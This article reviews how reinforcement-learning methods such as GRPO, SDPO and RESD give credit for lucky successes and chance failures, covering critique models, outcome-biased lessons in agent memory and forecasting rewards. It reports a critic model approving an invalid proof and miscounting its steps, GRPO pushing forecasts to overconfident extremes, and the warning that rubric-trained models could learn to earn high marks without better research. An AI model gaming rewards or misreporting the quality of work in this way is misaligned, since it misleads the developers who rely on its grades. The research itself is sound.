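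The critic also misses such steps. One problem asks for every function f on the positive integers that satisfies f(2m + 2n) = f(m)²⁰²¹ f(n)²⁰²¹. The solver correctly answered that f(n) is always 1. To rule out other functions, it wrote f(n) as c^α(n) and derived α(2m + 2n) = 2021(α(m) + α(n)). It then claimed that α(n) must be k·log₂ n. This formula doesn't satisfy the solver's own equation unless k is zero, because for m = n = 1 the left side is 2k and the right side is 0. The solver used an invalid step to reach the right answer, but the critic declared the solution "fully correct" and listed five correct steps, although the solution has only four. Kara and Ersoy present this solution as an example of a correct one.

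So none of these methods deliberately lowers the credit given to a lucky success, although the step-by-step critique could be adapted to do so. When a right answer contains an invalid step, the critic could treat it like a wrong answer, copy the solution up to the invalid step, and then replace that step. In the pupil's solution, the replacement would be 10 − x + 3 = 6. If this reduced the probability of the wrong minus sign from 0.30 to 0.03, the sign would get an advantage of −2.30, and the valid steps before it would keep their advantages.

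Adding outcome reward could cancel that correction. Hübotter and colleagues tested a mixture with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's advantage, without division by the standard deviation, and 0.1 on SDPO's. In a group where 54% of attempts succeed, GRPO gives every token of a success +0.46. The wrong minus sign would then get

0.9 × 0.46 + 0.1 × (−2.30) = +0.18

and still become more likely. With equal weights it would get −0.92.

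Karpathy said in October 2025 that current models have nothing that reviews their work as people do. These results make that claim partly out of date. SDPO, which appeared three months later, gives different parts of an attempt different credit, and RESD has the model write an explicit review. But Karpathy had in mind a review that starts from a success, whereas these methods are mainly used to find what went wrong in a failure. The training runs also used models of at most about 30 billion parameters, so they don't show that such reviews work at the scale of leading laboratories' models.

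### Signs that the training is going wrong

**Confident but mistaken reflections.** In another of Kara and Ersoy's examples, the problem asks how many solutions the equation 2x + 3y = 763 has. The solver correctly found infinitely many integer solutions. The reference answer was 127, which counts only non-negative ones, although the problem doesn't mention that restriction. The critic blamed the solver for ignoring the "non-negative constraints", then marked the step that concludes "infinitely many" as correct. A model trained on this critique learns to assume a condition the problem doesn't state.

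Small models are poor at critiquing attempts even when they have a solution to consult. In tests by Maniparambil and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B's critique of its own wrong attempt quoted text within five sentences of a real error only about 20% of the time. For GPT-5.2, the figure was 57% to 67%.

**A model may improve when given a solution, even if it doesn't use the content.** Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which self-distillation kept much of its gain with a worked solution to a different problem, even one that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. That gain can't come from finding the model's errors. Training a comparison model on mismatched feedback would show how much of an improvement depends on the feedback's content.

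The copy of the model that sees the solution has little reason to express doubt, and the model trained to match it without seeing the solution can become more certain than it should be. Cui and colleagues cite work in which self-distillation made models express less uncertainty, which improved results on familiar tasks and worsened them on unfamiliar ones. On average, SDPO's responses were less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues interpret as more efficient reasoning.

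The paper's own example is less reassuring. Asked to choose among four values for a chemical property of a molecule, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, reasoned in circles and chose wrongly. The SDPO model chose correctly in 764 tokens. But the printed extract of its answer gives only one reason, that the molecule's polarity keeps the value from being very high or very low, and calls 2.61 a "reasonable estimate". This doesn't derive the value, and with four options the correct choice could be a lucky guess. Someone would need to grade the reasoning in the shorter responses to know whether they are an improvement.

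**Loss of variety.** When Hübotter and colleagues also quoted the original attempt in the informed copy's prompt, the copy became more likely to repeat it. Before training, its new solutions produced the same program output as the original attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% without the quoted attempt. After training, the average entropy of the model's token choices was 0.23 rather than 0.38, and its accuracy was 44.5% rather than 48.3%. A sharp fall in entropy is an early sign that the model is exploring fewer approaches.

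Training can become unstable because the informed copy shares its weights with the model it trains, so its errors can feed back into later updates. When Hübotter and colleagues let the copy change as fast as the model, training eventually diverged, with a best score of 36.1%. Slowing the copy's changes raised that to about 50%. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, SDPO's accuracy collapsed, VPD's collapsed later, and GRPO stayed ahead of both.

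RESD improved faster than GRPO at first, even though it used one attempt per task and GRPO used eight. On one set of tasks, however, its performance declined after about 60 steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest using RESD until successes are common and then switching to GRPO. After the switch, lucky successes would again receive full credit.

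## Learning when outcomes are partly chance

Sound reasoning nearly always gives the right answer on a mathematics problem, but a sound choice often fails when it depends on a forecast or an unreliable tool. A model can therefore learn the wrong thing from such tasks even when the results are checked perfectly.

### One result and many

Suppose a log for the earlier invoice task shows that tool A succeeds 85% of the time and tool B 60% of the time, at the same cost. Choosing A is then sound, and choosing B for no reason is unsound, whether or not the chosen tool succeeds.

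Checking the invoices can't reveal which kind of choice the agent made, because a successful run looks the same with either tool. If a judge initially thinks the agent was equally likely to choose A or B, a success raises the probability of A only to 59%, and a failure lowers it to 27%. A judge who can see the log and the agent's choice can evaluate that choice without knowing the result.

Without a log, someone can still learn which tool is better by running each one repeatedly. If they run each tool once, A does better 34% of the time, B does better 9%, and they tie 57%. It takes about 20 runs of each for A to come out ahead 95% of the time. A conventional statistical test, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, needs about 50 runs of each. If B succeeded 80% of the time, the same test would need about 900.

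Even then, repetition only compares the tools, not the agent's reasons for choosing between them. An agent that always picks the first tool in the list will have an excellent record wherever A comes first. Many forecasts are about events that happen only once, so they have to be evaluated by scoring many different forecasts together. If each event has an 85% chance of happening, it takes about 65 events to distinguish a forecaster who says 85% from one who says 60% by their Brier scores.

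### When every attempt shares the same luck

With unreliable tools, chance mainly slows GRPO down. If half the attempts use each tool and chance affects each attempt independently, tool A gets an average advantage of +0.28 and tool B gets −0.28. The training signal is noisy, but on average it correctly favors tool A.

Forecasting is harder because GRPO scores every attempt in a group against the same event. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes/no outcome. They used the logarithmic score as the reward, which should be highest on average for an honest forecast. But with GRPO, a simple simulated model learned to predict 99% whenever the true probability was above one half and 1% whenever it was below.

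Dividing by the standard deviation causes this. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and half the forecasts in a group are 80% while the other half are 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecasts earn 0.12 more than the 80% forecasts. If it doesn't, they earn 0.69 less, so 80% is the better forecast on average. But after the division, the half that did better gets +1 and the other half gets −1, regardless of the size of the gap. The 90% forecasts therefore average 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 and become more likely. Without the division, they would average −0.02.

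Bereket and Leskovec found the same problem when Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real gene-editing experiments. Its calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Lessons written from chance results

An agent can also learn without changing its weights, by writing lessons from its runs and reading them before later ones. In Reflexion, an agent writes a reflection after a failed attempt. ReasoningBank extracts lessons from both successes and failures, with a different instruction for each. The instruction for failures is to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent that, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong.

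In October 2026, Nakayashiki tested whether such lessons let luck in one run affect the next decision. The study uses 256 artificial worlds, each with a recurring task and two tools like those in the invoice example. A log shows the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool, and no single further result would change which tool is better. Each world has four scripted previous runs, in which an agent chose the better or the worse tool and the choice succeeded or failed.

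Eleven models wrote lessons from these runs, using a lightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model was then given the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. The note was the lesson from that run, the lesson written when the same choice had the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki published the plan before collecting the 90,084 answers.

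When the better tool had failed by chance, readers given a lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Readers given an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success chose it only 0.4% of the time. The lesson contained no new evidence about the tools, and it had an effect only alongside the reported failure. Readers who saw the same lesson after a reported success chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

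Nakayashiki's main measure is how much more the previous result changed the choice with the lesson than with the irrelevant note:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

where 0.1 is the rate after a success in both cases. In half of the worlds, the log stated that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those worlds and 18.1 points in the others. When the log doesn't mention independence, a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken, so switching isn't clearly a mistake. The 4.2 points are therefore the better estimate of how often lessons caused plain errors.

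The models differed widely in how often they chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The table shows each model's rate with lessons written under the original instructions and under two rewritten versions.

| Model | Original | With a note on decision quality | One instruction for both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
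| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average of all 11** | **11.6%** | **7.5%** | **3.1%** |

Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences between models could come from how they wrote the lessons or how they read them. In one world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool. In another, Qwen 3.8 Max reasonably advised trying the other tool immediately if the first one failed during a run, but later misapplied this advice by starting the next run with the worse tool. Grok 4.7 called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not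 a health check" in a lesson, and also switched tools after reading it.

For the note on decision quality, the writer had to judge the decision only on what the agent knew before the outcome, and recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The other version used the same instruction after successes and failures, and invited the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. This version lowered the average further, but it made two changes at once, so the study can't show which one helped. Neither version clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

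The writer knew the result in every version, and no failure in the study reflected a real change in a tool's reliability. An instruction that makes writers more willing to change nothing might also keep them from noticing that a tool has broken.

**Lucky successes.** When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, readers with the lesson chose it 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for readers with the irrelevant note. The main measure was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. This measure detects only harm that depends on the result, because if lessons pushed readers toward the worse tool equally after successes and failures, the effects would cancel out.

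Favourable conditions also helped keep the rates low. Every reader had a log that contradicted the bad choice, and the scripted agent gave no reason for choosing the worse tool, so the writer had no persuasive but faulty argument to pass on. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note. An agent without a log, or with dozens of lessons from lucky successes, might do worse.

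The study's only author used language models for most of the design, programming, analysis and drafting. Another language model's re-implementation matched all 3,480 numbers it recomputed, and the data are public, but nobody has replicated the experiment. The tasks are synthetic, the readers named a tool without running it, and each model wrote each lesson only once. The study also did not test a note that repeats the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect may come from reading about the same failure twice.

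### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

Giving each choice credit for how much it changes the expected result removes the effect of luck. If tool A succeeds 85% of the time and tool B 60%, an agent that uses each half the time has an average success rate of 72.5%. Choosing A therefore gets a credit of +12.5 points and choosing B gets −12.5, whether or not the run succeeds. Counterfactual methods estimate this difference by replaying an attempt with another choice.

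*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small game. The opening move leads either to a "skill" branch, where the last move decides the reward, or to a "luck" branch, where a coin toss decides it. A good method should give the last move on the luck branch no credit, even when the player wins. Li and colleagues quote the chess champion Garry Kasparov on the importance of questioning success "as vigorously as you question failure."

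Their method replaces different sets of moves in a recorded game and keeps the recorded random events wherever the situation and move are unchanged. It then averages each move's contribution across these sets. In a version with 100 steps and noisy rewards, it learned to choose skill more reliably than ten other methods. Without the noise, several of the others matched or beat it. These experiments used small games and no language models.

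Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, applied a similar idea to language models that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search tool and the checker always give the same output for the same input, so the only luck is in the model's random choice of tokens. Surio and colleagues changed one decision in an attempt and reused the later random numbers, because new ones would mix the effect of the decision with luck in later token choices.

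The invoice tools show why this helps. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 decides whether each tool succeeds, with A succeeding if it is below 0.85 and B if it is below 0.60. B then never succeeds where A fails. After 11 such pairs of runs, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one in which only A succeeded, whereas separate luck required about 20 pairs. If B's success rate were 80%, the numbers would be 59 pairs with shared luck and about 330 with separate luck.

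The researchers estimated the true value of 1,036 decisions by making 128 extra attempts for each. Among the decisions whose value was not negligible, GRPO's credit had the wrong sign 31.8% of the time. The error rate fell to 21.7% with separate random numbers and to 6.9% with shared ones. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the method averaged 42.7% accuracy, compared with 37.4% when trained with GRPO. The method generated 70% more text than GRPO, but giving GRPO twice as many attempts raised its accuracy only to 38.1%.

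This kind of sharing requires tools that respond identically on a replay. A simulator could rerun a server failure with the same luck and a different tool, but nobody can do that with a real failure. Counterfactual credit also measures the effect of a choice, not the reason for it. An agent that picks A because it comes first in the list still gets +12.5, and a mathematical shortcut that happens to work would also get credit. These methods therefore reduce noise but don't correct a wrong target.

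Hindsight methods avoid replaying attempts by using what happened later to reassess earlier actions (*Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, 2026). *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to language models by refining the estimated value of each step after the attempt. But *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate luck from a real contribution. A model that reviews its own work after seeing the result may also show the outcome bias found in people.

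### Rewarding the reasoning behind a forecast

A developer can reward the quality of the research behind a forecast instead of whether the forecast proved correct. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) first examines 150 attempts by leading agents at 30 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The agents picked the correct outcome about as often when their research was flawed as when it wasn't, so rewarding correct answers would have done little to discourage the flaws.

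The agent researches a question in stages. At the end of every stage except the last, it writes a summary of its evidence and current probabilities. Another model, GLM-5.2, scores each stage on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping. Each of these five areas has three criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points. The reward is the average share of points earned across the five areas, or −1 if the stage contains a serious violation such as an invented fact. For example, a stage that earns 5 of 6 points in four areas and 2 of 6 for its probabilities gets a reward of 0.73.

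The researchers instructed the judge not to make its own forecast. They also trained only on questions whose answers were still unknown, so neither the agent nor the judge could look them up.

One example of better research is the trained agent's forecast of whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a given week. The agent first put the probability at 98%, after finding a reported high of $189.33. It then found that only prices after the question was created counted, and eventually lowered its forecast to 45%. The price did not reach $188 in the period that counted, but the correction would have been just as sound if it had.

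The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better, on two sets of real questions.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket-Sim (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B before training | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After learning from example research | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then rubric rewards with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Then rubric rewards with proximal policy optimization | 0.151 | 0.147 |
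| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market price | not reported | 0.134 |

The model trained with proximal policy optimization gave more than 90% confidence to 26 of the Polymarket-Sim forecasts, and all 26 were right. The market price still had a better Brier score than every model. The rules allowed agents to consult market prices, so some of their skill may have come from the market.

Chai and colleagues did not train a comparable model on outcomes, so their results don't show that the rubric works better than outcome reward. The gains on Polymarket-Sim after the example research are also small for a test of only 126 questions. When the agent worked without staged summaries and got one mark for the whole attempt, proximal policy optimization hardly changed the ForecastBench score and lowered accuracy on Polymarket-Sim from 69.8% to 65.1%.

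They also proved that marking each stage can reduce noise without changing the average update. The proof requires each mark to equal the change in the expected final result, but they did not show that the judge's marks do. Because those marks are the whole reward, the model could also learn to get high marks without improving its research.

### Judging the decision before the result

The practical rule is the one that the research on people suggested: have the model judge a decision on prior information before it sees or uses the outcome. No study described here has tested this directly against judging with the outcome in view. Nakayashiki's writers always knew the result, and Chai and colleagues had no judge that knew it for comparison. But the rule addresses the problem in both studies, and it is simple to apply:

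1. Before acting, the agent records what it knows, its options, the odds it expects and the reason for its choice.

2. A session that can't see the result judges whether the choice follows from that record. This verdict determines whether to encourage the choice.

3. The agent then uses the result only to update its facts. In one of Nakayashiki's sample logs, one more failure would lower the better tool's rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%, so the choice should stay the same.

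4. The agent also checks whether recent results are too unlikely under the old record. A tool that works 85% of the time fails four times in a row in about one of 2,000 sets of four runs. After four straight failures, the tool has probably changed, and the agent should investigate or switch.

A saved lesson should include the verdict, the updated counts, and when any recovery advice applies. If it includes advice to try B after A fails during a run, it should also include a note that the next run starts with A.

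Outcomes can also test the judge, since over many decisions, the ones it rates as sound should succeed more often than comparable ones it rates as unsound. If the true success rates are 85% and 60%, about 50 decisions of each kind are usually enough to detect the difference.
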